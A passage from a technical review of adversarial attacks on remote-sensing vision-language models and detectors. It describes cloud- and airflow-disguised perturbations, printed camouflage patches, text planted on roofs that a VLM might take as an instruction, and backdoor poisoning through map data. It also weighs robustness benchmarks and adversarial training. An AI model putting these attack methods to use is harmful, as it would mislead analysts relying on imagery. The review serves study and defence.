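A more basic objection is that a changed output may not be an error. After the attack, the image shows cloud, so a retriever that returns the text "a cloudy remote sensing image" has described it correctly.

Han and colleagues used a language model to judge answers and told it to count any mention of weather as a hallucination if the original texts and answer did not support it. The judge did not see the altered image, so it could count a correct mention of a visible cloud as a hallucination.

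The examples in the paper range from harmless to serious. Asked about a farming scene, GeoChat still described the fields and crossing roads and only added clouds over them, so its answer was right about everything visible. Asked how many buildings another image contained, Qwen2.5-VL described numerous buildings before the attack, but afterwards it answered that there were none and that the image mostly showed cloud. An analyst could take this to mean that the land is empty. In a third case, the attack seems to have helped. Asked whether an image showed a meadow or an airplane, three of the six models switched from "meadow" to "airplane", which was apparently correct.

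The objection therefore rules out only some of the successes. The harmful cases are those where the answer omits or misstates something about the ground that a person could still see through or around the cloud. There are fewer than 172 of these, but how many fewer is unclear. Real cloud can cause the same errors, and an attacker's main advantage is choosing where the cloud appears and how thick it is.

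The disguise is also imperfect. Han and colleagues showed one altered image to 30 people, and 21 thought the cloud looked artificial. Of the 37 VLMs that gave a usable answer, 19 also classified it as artificial. But the test had no real cloudy image for comparison, so it can't show how many people would have thought a real cloud looked artificial too.

### AirflowAttack and infrared images

Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work at night and through some smoke. Moving air of uneven temperature can distort their images. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, July 2026) disguises its attack as this distortion. Unlike CloudWeb, the attack is a universal perturbation, meaning that the same pattern of lighter and darker swirls is applied to every image.

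The pattern $\delta$ combines a fixed picture of turbulent air, $P$, with a correction $R$ that the attack learns:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\epsilon \tanh(aP + 0.6R) \odot G,\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

The factor $a$ sets the strength of the air picture, and the mask $G$ limits the pattern to places where the air picture is strong. To keep the correction smooth, the attack enlarges it from a grid of 32 by 32 numbers and blurs it. With $a$, that makes 1,025 numbers to learn. (The paper gives 325, which does not match its own formula.)

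The attack trains these numbers on a CLIP model that Su and colleagues had fine-tuned for infrared. One term in the training objective lowers the model's confidence in the scene type it originally predicted, and a second keeps the pattern similar to the air picture. Su and colleagues then added the finished pattern to 9,720 test images and ran five CLIP-type models on them. They counted any change in a model's top prediction as a success.

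The average success rate was 48.5%, ranging from 38.3% on the larger OpenAI CLIP model to 54.2% on the model used for training. Four simpler disturbances, which imitate atmospheric turbulence, sensor stripes, hot and cold spots, and sensor drift, had average success rates between 27.7% and 37.0%.

**AirflowAttack's budget** is 100/255, more than six times GeoThreat's, but its pattern changes a pixel by only 3.4 levels on average, with a peak of about 88. In one set of examples, the turbulence and stripe patterns changed the images more on average than AirflowAttack did. The strong patches still matter to the attack's success. The success rate on a smaller set of images fell from 42.2% to 12.9% when the budget was reduced to 20/255, which is still above GeoThreat's.

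**A random-noise baseline** is missing from the main comparison. Su and colleagues regard it as a separate question, but their definition of success makes it important. The models choose among many overlapping scene names, often with little confidence, so almost any disturbance will cause some changes between names that mean nearly the same thing. In one example, a model's first choice changed from "grey river" to "river", which counts as a success under their definition.

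The closest substitute is a test with the attack term switched off, which left essentially just the air picture. This pattern still succeeded in 38.5% to 39.5% of cases, against 47.9% for the full attack on the same images. Optimisation therefore added about nine percentage points, and roughly four fifths of the success came from laying a swirl pattern over the image. In another test, the full pattern changed the closest caption for 94% to 99% of images. Ordinary blur had a similar effect in the CloudWeb experiments, where it changed the closest text for 83% to 97% of queries.

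The advantage over simple disturbances mostly disappears with VLMs that write answers. Su and colleagues asked six of these models to name the main type of scene. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Unaltered | AirflowAttack | Turbulence | Sensor stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
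| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| GeoChat | 24.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 20.7 |
| H2RSVLM | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 21.6 |

AirflowAttack was the most effective attack on three models, but it beat turbulence by at most two percentage points. The exact percentages fit a sample of 820 images better than the stated 1,000, so two points would be about 16 images. The models also did poorly on this task before any attack.

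Qwen2.5-VL's score for describing infrared features rose from 86.6% to 94.4% under attack, which Su and colleagues attribute to the model mistaking the swirls for real heat patterns. However, all four simple disturbances also raised the score to about 94%, so the effect has little to do with airflow. The question lists the features to mention, such as high contrast and dark regions, so a higher score may only mean that the model repeated more of the list.

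The most serious doubt concerns the images. They come from five captioned collections, including RSICD, RS5M and SkyScript, which consist mostly of ordinary optical images. Su and colleagues selected images whose file name or metadata contained a sign of infrared and no sign of colour, and they call these images "infrared-style". They do not report which sensors took them or whether pixel brightness corresponds to temperature. Scene names such as "white roofs" and "white road" would be odd for thermal images, in which white normally represents heat or cold, not paint. If many of the images are really grey optical pictures, the experiment shows how models react to a smooth pattern on a grey image but very little about thermal cameras. No one has produced the pattern with real warm air, which would move between images. Printed patches that fool infrared VLMs are a separate approach that changes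 the scene itself.

A smooth veil seems to work best on places that a model recognises by broad texture, and less well where sharp, regular structures remain visible. This may hold for other images too. On the model used for training, the pattern changed the answer for all nine desert images and ten of eleven beaches, but for only two of nineteen dense residential areas. Answers about objects also changed less than answers about the type of scene. The samples are small, but the results fit CloudWeb's failure on the baseball field.

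### Radar and hyperspectral images

Gradient attacks also work on classifiers for radar and hyperspectral images, but they can't be disguised as weather as easily. Imaging radar sends out microwaves and records their echo. At the usual wavelengths, microwaves pass through cloud, so a white cloud in a radar image would be suspicious. However, radar images have a natural grain called speckle, which can hide a noise-like perturbation. To get the same effect from the ground, an attacker would have to change the echo, for instance with metal reflectors.

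A hyperspectral sensor records a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands instead of three colours. With 200 bands, an attacker who can edit the file can alter about 67 times as many values per pixel. But a convincing fake cloud is harder to make, because water and ice absorb some wavelengths much more strongly than others, so a veil of equal brightness in every band would not match a real cloud's spectrum.

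## Changing the scene on the ground, and who can alter the image

GeoThreat, CloudWeb and AirflowAttack alter a digital image before giving it to the model. Outside a laboratory, an attacker first needs access to the image file. Someone who lays a printed sheet on a car roof doesn't need the file, but the printed pattern has to work despite the distance, the viewing angle, the light and any later processing of the image by software.

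### From the ground to the model

An attacker could interfere at several points between a satellite's sensor and the VLM that interprets the image. The sensor records brightness values, which the satellite sends by radio to a ground station. Software then corrects distortions, combines the colour bands, fits the result to a map grid and usually compresses it. The finished image goes into an archive, and a customer's VLM may receive only a small, resized piece of it.

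| Point in the chain | What an attacker could change | What the attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Objects and surfaces | Access to the site and a pattern large enough for the camera to resolve |
| Sensor | The recorded signal | A strong light or radio source in the sensor's view at the right moment |
| Radio link and ground station | Raw data | Control of the station or a way past the link's encryption |
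| Processing | Corrected images | An insider or a break-in at the operator |
| Archive and delivery | The finished file | Access to a server, an account or the copy that the model will receive |
| Training data | What the model learns | A way to add or edit training examples |

An article in Lawfare names ground stations, data-processing systems and analytic platforms as possible military targets. The article is about the law of war rather than adversarial images, but an intruder who wanted to alter images would also be interested in these systems.

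The best place to add a faint perturbation is the last copy of the image before it reaches the model. A perturbation added to the raw data would have to survive every later correction and resizing. An attacker at the ground station would also have to guess which part of the scene the customer will request.

Sometimes the attacker supplies the image and doesn't need to break into a system to alter it. If a relief agency used a VLM to assess drone photographs that claimants sent in, any claimant could alter a photograph before sending it. Similarly, if a system collected images from social media, anyone could alter an image before posting it.

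Running the model on the satellite removes most of the points where someone could edit the image file, but it does not protect against an adversarial pattern placed on the ground.

Radar sensors are more realistic targets than ordinary cameras because a transmitter on the ground can add its own signal to the echo. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites two news reports from 2023 about electromagnetic interference over Crimea. Such interference can spoil part of a radar image, but making a model detect something specific that isn't there would take much finer control.

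### Patches as camouflage

A camouflage net has to cover most of an aircraft, and the outline often remains recognisable. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) asked whether a much smaller patch could hide the aircraft from software. The team, which included Dutch defence ministry staff, expected that operators would increasingly look only at what an automatic detector had flagged in drone footage, so a person might never see an aircraft that the detector missed.

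The researchers digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and aerial images, then ran the detector YOLOv2 on them. They measured average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, and took the detector's own results on unaltered images as 100%. They used patches of random noise as a control.

| Patch | Optimised pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, a fifth of its width and length | 5.6% | 52.3% |
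| On the aircraft, a tenth of its width and length | 37.8% | 94.0% |
| Beside the aircraft, a fifth of its width and length | 83.3% | 99.0% |

The larger patch had the greatest effect, but nearly half of that effect came from covering part of the aircraft. The smaller patch gives clearer evidence that the pattern matters, because noise of the same size had little effect. A less colourful version, which would be harder for a person to spot, was much less effective.

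One pattern worked for many types of aircraft and in any orientation. But Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch or put one on a real aircraft. They expected a printed version to work because others had used printed patches to hide people from detectors, though at much shorter distances.

### Printed patches on real cars

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first tests with real objects. The researchers filmed three cars in a side street from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They placed some adversarial patches on the car's roof and laid others as strips on the ground around it, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car.

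The detector was YOLOv3, retrained to find cars from above. It gives each possible object an objectness score, which is its confidence that something is there. The table shows how far this score fell in the side street. The printed results are for parked cars in sunlight, and the digital and printed figures are averaged slightly differently.

| Test | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
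| Digital, random pattern | 29% | 22% |
| Digital, optimised pattern | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The strips worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse in physical ones. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. The strips were also only 20 centimetres wide, so their pattern would blur sooner than the roof patch's.

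A detector can still find a car after an attack lowers the car's score. A car that starts at 0.9 and loses a quarter of its score stays above 0.5, the threshold that Du and colleagues used when they labelled their images. In one example with strips, the score fell below that threshold, from 0.91 to 0.29.

The results varied more in the car park, where the score fell by 79% for a blue car in the shade, 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one. Random patterns had lowered scores by 51% on average in the digital test of the same car park. Du and colleagues did not print any random patterns, so it is unclear whether the optimised pattern lowered the grey and white cars' scores more than covering their roofs with a random pattern would have.

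Woo and Lee repeated the digital part in 2026 and also measured the detector's accuracy, which was 56% on clean images of the side street. Optimised roof patches cut it to 6% and random ones to 20%, so the random patches caused about 70% as much loss as the optimised ones. For strips around the car, the proportion was about 60%. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns, but their objectness scores support this better than the accuracy figures do. Their table of physical results reproduces the earlier measurements by Du and colleagues, so it is not a second test with real cars.

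Both papers conclude that simulating rain, fog or snow while computing a patch does not help. The objectness scores support this, but the patches that Woo and Lee computed with simulated weather reduced detection accuracy slightly more than those computed without it in all six comparisons.

Du and colleagues knew the detector's parameters and optimised the patches on hundreds of photographs taken at the site from the same heights as the later test. A real attacker might lack these advantages. To take similar photographs, an attacker would have to know roughly where the camera would be, which is plausible for a fixed camera on a building but less so for a passing drone.

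They also present the results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, although they tested no satellite images. The roof patches measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the resolution of the UC Merced images, such a patch would be four pixels long and three wide, and the strips would be narrower than a pixel, so little of a detailed pattern would be visible. Larger targets have room for larger patches, and one a fifth as long as a 36-metre airliner would be about 7 metres, or 24 pixels, across.

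### Patterns in the background

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, altered only the object's surroundings. They placed model aircraft on printed sheets whose pattern filled the space around the wings and fuselage, and photographed them from above. The experiment used 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400 and 20 detectors.

When the researchers tested each pattern on the detector used to compute it, ten of the 20 detectors found none of the aircraft. The others still found some, with low average confidence. A pattern computed on a small version of YOLOv5 also hid every aircraft from seven other detectors, including RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN. A pattern computed on the older YOLOv2 transferred poorly, which Lian and colleagues attribute to a weak detector providing too little information to learn from.

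In a comparison picture, patches from an earlier method barely affected the detector, even at the same size and in the same position, so an unusual background alone does not explain the result. The new pattern also kept working when the team changed the lighting and camera angle.

Position made a large difference. In the digital test, the patterns lay beside the aircraft instead of around them, and most detectors kept more than half their accuracy. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), a companion paper, likewise states that a pattern works better when it is larger and closer to the target.

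Of all the patch experiments, this one bears most directly on the claim that interpreting overhead images depends on context. The aircraft was fully visible, but changing only the ground right next to its wings made the detector miss it. However, the detector may not have relied on the airport setting. Detectors combine neighbouring pixels into shared features, so the pattern could have corrupted the features of the wing itself. To test whether the wider scene matters, the researchers could have put the model aircraft on an ordinary but unlikely surface, such as a picture of a ploughed field.

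Scale models also leave out much of the difficulty of the real task. A 36-metre airliner is 9 centimetres long at 1:400. At full size, a square sheet around it would cover about 1,300 square metres, and the attacker would have to keep it flat, clean and in position until the satellite passed. A person looking at the image would notice the sheet at once, so the method is a threat mainly where software decides which images people see.

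### What changes when the victim is a VLM

These patch experiments used object detectors, not VLMs. Their patterns lower an objectness score, which a VLM that writes answers doesn't have. The surrounding scene is also harder to suppress. If a patch disrupted the image tokens for one aircraft, the runway and terminal would still be visible, and a model asked what kind of place it sees could still answer "airport".

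A physical attacker also controls much less of the image. GeoThreat can change every pixel by up to 6%, while a patch changes only the pixels it covers, though it can change those completely. A patch 7 metres across fills just under 1% of a UC Merced image and about 0.06% of the sharpest AID image. That could be enough to change a count of aircraft, but a physical attack would probably need something much larger to change the description of the whole scene.

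VLMs already miss many small or crowded objects in clean images, so small objects may go undetected without an attack. A test of adversarial patches would therefore need unpatched objects and objects with random patterns for comparison.

Colour makes little difference to a thermal camera, so a patch designed to fool a VLM that interprets infrared images has to differ from its surroundings in temperature or in how strongly it gives off heat.

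VLMs can also read text in images, which gives them a weakness that conventional detectors lack. A model might treat words on a roof as a description of the building, or even as an instruction. The attacker would not need a surrogate encoder or any calculation, and the attack would not depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

Whether the model can read the words depends on how much ground each pixel covers. If a letter has to be about seven pixels high, it must be 2.1 metres tall at 0.3 metres per pixel. In an AID image covering 300 metres and reduced to 224 pixels, it must be more than 9 metres tall. From a low drone, at 2 centimetres per pixel, 14 centimetres is enough. Planted text is therefore much more practical against drones than against satellites. People could also read it, but such writing is not suspicious in itself, since runways carry numbers and some warehouses have the owner's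 name on the roof.

### Changing what the model learns

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples instead of the image the model will later interpret. One form is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an image contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. At least two papers, from 2022 and 2023, cover backdoors in models trained on satellite and other remote sensing data.

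Because captions are scarce, remote sensing VLMs rely on sources that outsiders can influence, such as volunteers' map data and public collections of web images. An attacker who relabelled enough map features before the developers copied the data could in principle teach a model false associations without access to a satellite. The false labels would have to get past the map's other editors and the developers' filters, and a few among millions might have no effect unless they shared a distinctive trigger.

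If a model's encoder is frozen, as in GeoChat, poisoned overhead images could affect only the parts after the encoder. But a backdoor in a widely reused encoder would pass into every VLM built on it.

### Fake satellite images made for people

Fabricated satellite images became a common form of propaganda in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report, describes a pair of before-and-after images that the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted on X. They appeared to show the destruction of American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers cited in the report identified the picture as an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the previous year.

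DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes fake satellite imagery as a new type of deception in that war, at a time when people have become better at spotting doctored pictures of celebrities and cities. Few people know what a damaged radar station should look like from orbit. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, the New York Times found more than 110 fake images and videos of all kinds in the first two weeks of the war. If genuine satellite images are also harder to obtain, observers have less to compare the fakes with.

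These fakes are not adversarial examples. Their makers want people to see destruction, so a VLM that reported a ruined base would be describing the picture correctly. With an adversarial example, a person would still see an intact base while the model reported ruins. Making a fake requires no knowledge of any VLM, and checking the encoder for suspicious perturbations would not expose it. The problem is where the picture came from, as it was with the Bahrain image.

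The two kinds of deception can still end up in the same system. If a military collects public images automatically and has a VLM summarise them, a fake made for social media could enter an intelligence report even if no one attacked the VLM.

### How security analysts see the threat

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that military reliance on AI analysis creates an opportunity to corrupt data as a strategy. The systems work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own sources with commercial and public ones. They list synthetic imagery, forged documents and mass disinformation among the means, and warn that an attempt to fool one targeting system could also harm civilians or escalate a conflict.

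To illustrate the risk of combining sources, the article describes how the US military almost boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system, using signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article does not present the incident as the result of an attack or mention satellite images in connection with it.

*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) looks at arms control, where inspectors use satellite images to monitor nuclear sites. It lists four threats: data poisoning, model evasion (including adversarial images and patches), data inference (working out what a model's training data contained) and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). For VLMs built on CLIP, extraction may be largely unnecessary, since an attacker can download a similar encoder. The proposed defences include controlling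 access to data and models, training staff and planning for failures.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is more reserved. It argues that military AI's vulnerabilities are not new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences become more serious once commanders depend on AI to see and decide under pressure. The comparison with cyber risks fits attacks on image files, where the hard part is often an ordinary computer break-in. It fits patches and planted text less well, because the attacker never accesses the victim's computers.

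Neither the Tehran Times image nor the ship incident is a case of an adversarial example fooling an image model. A real case could be hard to recognise. If a VLM overlooked an aircraft carrying an adversarial patch, the error would look to the operator like an ordinary mistake, and these models make many. To show that an attack had occurred, investigators would need the exact file the model received and an independent image of the same place from about the same time.

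## How remote sensing models hold up under ordinary image degradation

Cloud, blur, noise and compression often degrade satellite and drone images with no attacker involved. Several teams have measured how much accuracy VLMs lose on such images. A small loss is encouraging for everyday use, but it is very weak evidence that the model would withstand an attack.

### Average damage and the worst case

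A test of ordinary degradation applies typical damage to many images and averages the results. Li and colleagues, who built the REOBench benchmark, define the loss as

$$\Delta = P\big[f(x) = y\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[P\big[f(c(x)) = y\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the model's accuracy on clean images $x$ with correct answers $y$. The second is its accuracy after damage $c$, averaged over all the kinds of damage in the test. An attack depends on a different quantity, which is the share of images for which at least one permitted change $\delta$ produces an error:

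$$P\big[\exists\, \delta \in S:\; f(x+\delta) \neq y\big]$$

Suppose 1,000 different clouds are equally likely to drift over an airport, and a model mistakes the airport for farmland under 10 of them. Real weather will fool the model 1% of the time. An attacker who can choose the cloud needs only one of those 10, and can look for it by trying clouds at random. Trying 88 on a copy of the model, the number used in CloudWeb, gives a 59% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁸) of finding one. A second model that fails under 50 of the clouds will fail five times as often in real weather, but an attacker who can try all 1,000 will succeed against either model.

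Han and colleagues found that clouds made of random noise caused the retriever GeoRSCLIP to return weather text for 5.57% of queries, while clouds selected using CloudWeb did so for 43.29%.

The gap between ordinary degradation and deliberate attacks seems even wider with fine noise. REOBench's random noise, with a standard deviation of 4% to 8% of the colour range, lowered GeoChat's accuracy in naming scenes by 3.5 percentage points. GeoThreat's perturbations are about the same size, changing each colour value by at most 6%. Yet Fu and colleagues got GeoChat to describe the attacker's target image in 72% to 75% of cases. The images and tasks differ, but the size of the change clearly isn't the most important factor.

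### Twelve kinds of damage

REOBench covers twelve kinds of image degradation, each at five severities. Three simulate the effects of atmosphere and lighting (cloud, haze, and changes in brightness and contrast). Six simulate faults in the sensor or transmission: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing stripes and JPEG compression. The last three rotate, shrink or shift the image. Li and colleagues tested models on six tasks: naming the scene, outlining land cover, detecting objects, captioning, answering questions and locating a described object.

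The table gives their results for naming the scene in 2,000 images from AID. The models in the first row learned mainly by reconstructing hidden parts of images, without any text.

| Type of model | How it names the scene | Accuracy on clean images | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct masked images | Added classifier | 72–91% | 12.2–29.4 |
| RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP | Added classifier | 95–97% | 5.1–8.3 |
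| RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP | Zero-shot | 66–81% | 5.6–5.7 |
| VLMs that write, such as GeoChat | Zero-shot | 66–88% | 3.9–5.0 |

Li and colleagues suggest that matching images to captions teaches a model the meaning of a scene, which changes little when the pixels are noisy. A model that learns to reconstruct pixels must encode fine detail, so damage to that detail reduces its performance more.

This fits the results for naming scenes but not those for detecting objects, where the reconstruction models lost 5.5 to 8.5 points and the CLIP-type models lost a similar 5.5 to 6.4. Any protection from captions may therefore apply mainly to judgements about the whole image.

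Unlike most of the other models, the VLMs that write answers were tested zero-shot, meaning without extra training for the task. Some were also much less accurate on clean images, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of clean accuracy, these VLMs lost 5% to 7%, about the same as the larger RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP models with an added classifier. The reconstruction models still lost 17% to 35%, so the difference in starting accuracy doesn't explain their weakness.

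The losses also vary widely by kind of damage, which the averages don't show. Motion blur lowered GeoChat's score by 17 points, over a third of its total loss across the twelve kinds, and shrinking the image lowered it by nearly 10. Cloud lowered it by only 0.6 points, or about 12 images in 2,000.

The losses in answering questions were smaller still, at most 1.6 points for any model, but a small loss can mean that a model barely uses the image. LHRS-Bot answered 35.72% of the questions correctly on clean images and the same share under seven of the nine kinds of damage in that test. Li and colleagues count it among the less sensitive models, but it seems more likely that its answers depended mostly on the question. *TerraAgent* (2026) cites a result from another set of questions, RSVQA-LR, where a model that never saw the images got 80.90% right, compared with 87.14% for a model that did.

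### How realistic the damage is

The severities in REOBench are fairly arbitrary. At the mildest level, the change in brightness and contrast adds zero and multiplies by one, which leaves the image unchanged. Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, point out that REOBench's severities are not tied to any sensor's specifications. They based their own on the published requirements for the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. For example, Sentinel-2 must measure brightness to within 5%, so they tested errors of 3%, 8% and 15%.

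One study tested seven pre-trained image encoders rather than VLMs. On one set of Sentinel-2 scenes, the encoder DINOv3-Sat lost 81% of its accuracy when images were made four times coarser, but only 0.5% when brightness was off by 15%. RAMEN, an encoder that accounts for resolution, lost 16% and 17.5% in the same tests. On four of the five datasets, the ranking of encoders by accuracy lost to coarser images was nearly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy lost to brightness errors. If robustness doesn't carry over from one ordinary defect to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to adversarial attacks.

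Heavier image degradation doesn't always make a model perform worse. RAMEN got better at outlining burnt land as the images got coarser, perhaps because burn scars are large and fairly uniform. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) raises the same possibility for VLMs in general, since their language component may partly make up for a poor image.

Real cloud may also do more harm than the synthetic cloud in REOBench. In *CBEN* (2026), which uses cloudy satellite images, models fine-tuned on clear images scored 17 to 29 points lower than models fine-tuned on cloudy ones. However, these models also received radar images, and training on cloudy images taught them to rely more on the radar. That would not help a model like GeoChat, which only takes ordinary images.

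### Cloud, fog and a reworded question

In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) degraded the image and the question together. Their synthetic weather combines a cloud mask with fog, lower contrast, extra brightness and some blur. They set its overall strength to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A language model then reworded each question in one of four styles: casual and conversational, long and indirect, reduced to keywords, or phrased as if by someone under pressure or in a particular job. The researchers checked every reworded question by hand to make sure its meaning had not changed.

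The table shows percentage accuracy before and after both changes. The scenes are 3,000 images from AID, and the questions come from RSVQA-LR. The last column is for drawing a box around a described object.

| Model | Naming scenes | Answering questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (general) | 48.13 → 43.40 | 62.32 → 48.69 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 68.23 → 63.33 | 71.38 → 58.34 | 53.95 → 49.35 |
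| InternVL3.5-8B (general) | not tested | not tested | 55.20 → 45.55 |
| GeoChat | 65.43 → 39.28 | 80.98 → 48.97 | 25.15 → 7.35 |
| RemoteReasoner | 65.37 → 54.63 | 68.68 → 53.37 | 36.85 → 27.75 |
| GeoPix | not tested | 62.76 → 54.47 | 33.30 → 18.20 |
| EarthDial | not tested | 92.84 → 79.96 | 31.65 → 27.60 |

GeoChat lost 26 points in naming scenes, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 5. Min and colleagues also had each model answer five times under each condition and compared its most frequent answers. GeoChat's most frequent answer stayed the same for 48% of the scenes and Qwen's for 82%.

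### Separating the image from the question

GeoChat lost 26 points on AID in this test but only 4 in REOBench. Its accuracy on clean images was almost the same in both tests (65.43% and 65.85%), so the difference comes from what the researchers changed, which in REOBench did not include the question.

Image damage by itself seems too weak to explain the loss. REOBench tested each effect in Min and colleagues' weather separately, and GeoChat lost 0.6 points to cloud, 1.3 to haze, 1.2 to brightness and contrast, and 2.5 to blur, less than 6 in total. But defects can do more harm together. When Faruk and colleagues combined several, the loss was up to 38 points larger than from the worst one alone. *SenseBench* (2026) likewise reports that VLMs are much worse at recognising image defects when several occur at once.

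A comparison with LLaVA-1.5 is more informative because GeoChat uses the same image encoder, although it takes larger images. With the same weather and the same reworded questions, LLaVA-1.5 lost under 5 points in naming scenes. If the weather had wiped out the information in the encoder's output, LLaVA-1.5 should have had a large loss too. GeoChat's extra loss probably arises in the parts its developers trained on questions with fairly uniform wording.

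The results on questions from RSVQA-LR also suggest that the new wording lowered accuracy. GeoChat's accuracy on these questions fell from 81% to 49%, yet the model that never saw the images got 81% right. A model that recognises the type of question might therefore lose little accuracy without the image. That model was not GeoChat, and a misleading image could be worse than none, but a drop of 32 points is still hard to explain without the new wording.

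Fu, Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the OmniEarth tests, where GeoChat sometimes repeated the same character over and over when the input was incomplete or ambiguous. They suspect that training on many questions of the same form teaches models to rely on that form.

Some of the loss may also come from the scoring. During training, Min and colleagues counted scene names and short answers as correct only if they exactly matched the reference answer. If they scored the test the same way, a correct answer in a full sentence would count as wrong, and a chatty question makes such an answer more likely.

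In a separate test of locating objects, however, Min and colleagues raised the strength of the weather effects from 0.10 to 0.85, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 53.85% to 35.70%. Half of that loss came between strengths of 0.50 and 0.70, just above the level in the main test.

Giving GeoChat the cloudy image with the original question, and then the clean image with the reworded one, would show the effect of each change separately. Min and colleagues used both combinations to generate training examples for their own, more robust model, but their comparison of existing models reports only the two changes together. The 26-point difference is therefore a poor guide to how GeoChat would respond to an attack on the image alone. Most of the attack experiments keep the question the same, as REOBench does.

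### Whether training on overhead images makes a model more fragile

Not all the specialised models in Min and colleagues' test were more fragile than the general ones, although GeoChat's results could suggest that specialised models are. In answering questions, GeoPix and EarthDial each lost about 13% to 14% of their clean accuracy, compared with 18% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 22% for LLaVA-1.5.

These models also differ in size, age and design, so comparing one model before and after extra training is more useful. Min and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on clean overhead images with standard questions. Its accuracy in locating objects rose from 53.95% to 56.40% on clean inputs but fell from 49.35% to 46.25% on altered ones. Relative to clean inputs, the alterations reduced accuracy by 8.5% before fine-tuning and by 18% after.

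Li and colleagues got a different result when they similarly fine-tuned GeoChat on another set of overhead images. The share of its score lost to image damage stayed at 4.4% for captions, but fell from 2.8% to 1.5% for answering questions and from 12% to under 6% for locating objects. The comparison is inexact because GeoChat was already a specialised model. But the extra training did not make it more fragile when the questions stayed the same, so narrow training may mainly make a model more sensitive to how people phrase their questions.

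OmniEarth also includes questions about degraded images, on which the specialised model GeoChat scored 25.3% and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.9%. Fu, Liu and colleagues conclude that specialised models are less robust, with scores below 30%. However, their table shows higher scores for three specialised models, VHM (37.8%), EarthDial (39.6%) and GeoRSCLIP (57.8%), the last of which is the highest score of any model. The benchmark gives no scores for the same questions with clean images, so a model with a low score might do poorly on these questions even without degradation.

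Two other comparisons tested different skills. *SenseBench* tested how well 29 VLMs recognise and describe image defects. General models did better on defects common in photographs, while specialised models did better on those typical of satellite images. *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (2026) compared how well image encoders find similar overhead images. Specialised encoders often lost much of their accuracy on scenes unlike those they were trained on, while general encoders were more stable. Weakness on unfamiliar scenes doesn't necessarily imply weakness on degraded images.

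The attack studies are also inconclusive. GeoThreat fooled the specialised models more easily than the general ones in classification, but not in captioning.

With CloudWeb, GeoRSCLIP was the easiest model to fool and RemoteCLIP, the other specialised retriever, was the hardest. The three general CLIP models fell in between.

REOBench tested the same two models at the same size, with an added classifier. GeoRSCLIP, which CloudWeb fools more often, held up better than RemoteCLIP under ordinary cloud and haze. Cloud lowered GeoRSCLIP's score by 0.9 points and RemoteCLIP's by 1.5, while haze lowered them by 4.0 and 9.4. One likely reason the REOBench and CloudWeb results differ is that the classifier could only choose among types of place, whereas a retriever can also match the image to a text about clouds.

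## Training models to resist perturbed images

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by attacking it while it learns. The developers alter each training image so that it misleads the model in its current state, then adjust the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

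The inner part of the training objective is an attack that searches for the perturbation $\delta$, within the budget $\epsilon$, that gives the largest loss on an image $x$ with the correct answer $y$. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Training on randomly damaged images would replace the maximum loss with an average loss.

Developers can't find the exact perturbation that maximizes a large network's error, so they approximate it with a few gradient steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). They have to repeat the procedure for every batch of images because the model changes during training, and a perturbation that misled it earlier may no longer work. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that the procedure often adds five to ten times the computing of ordinary training.

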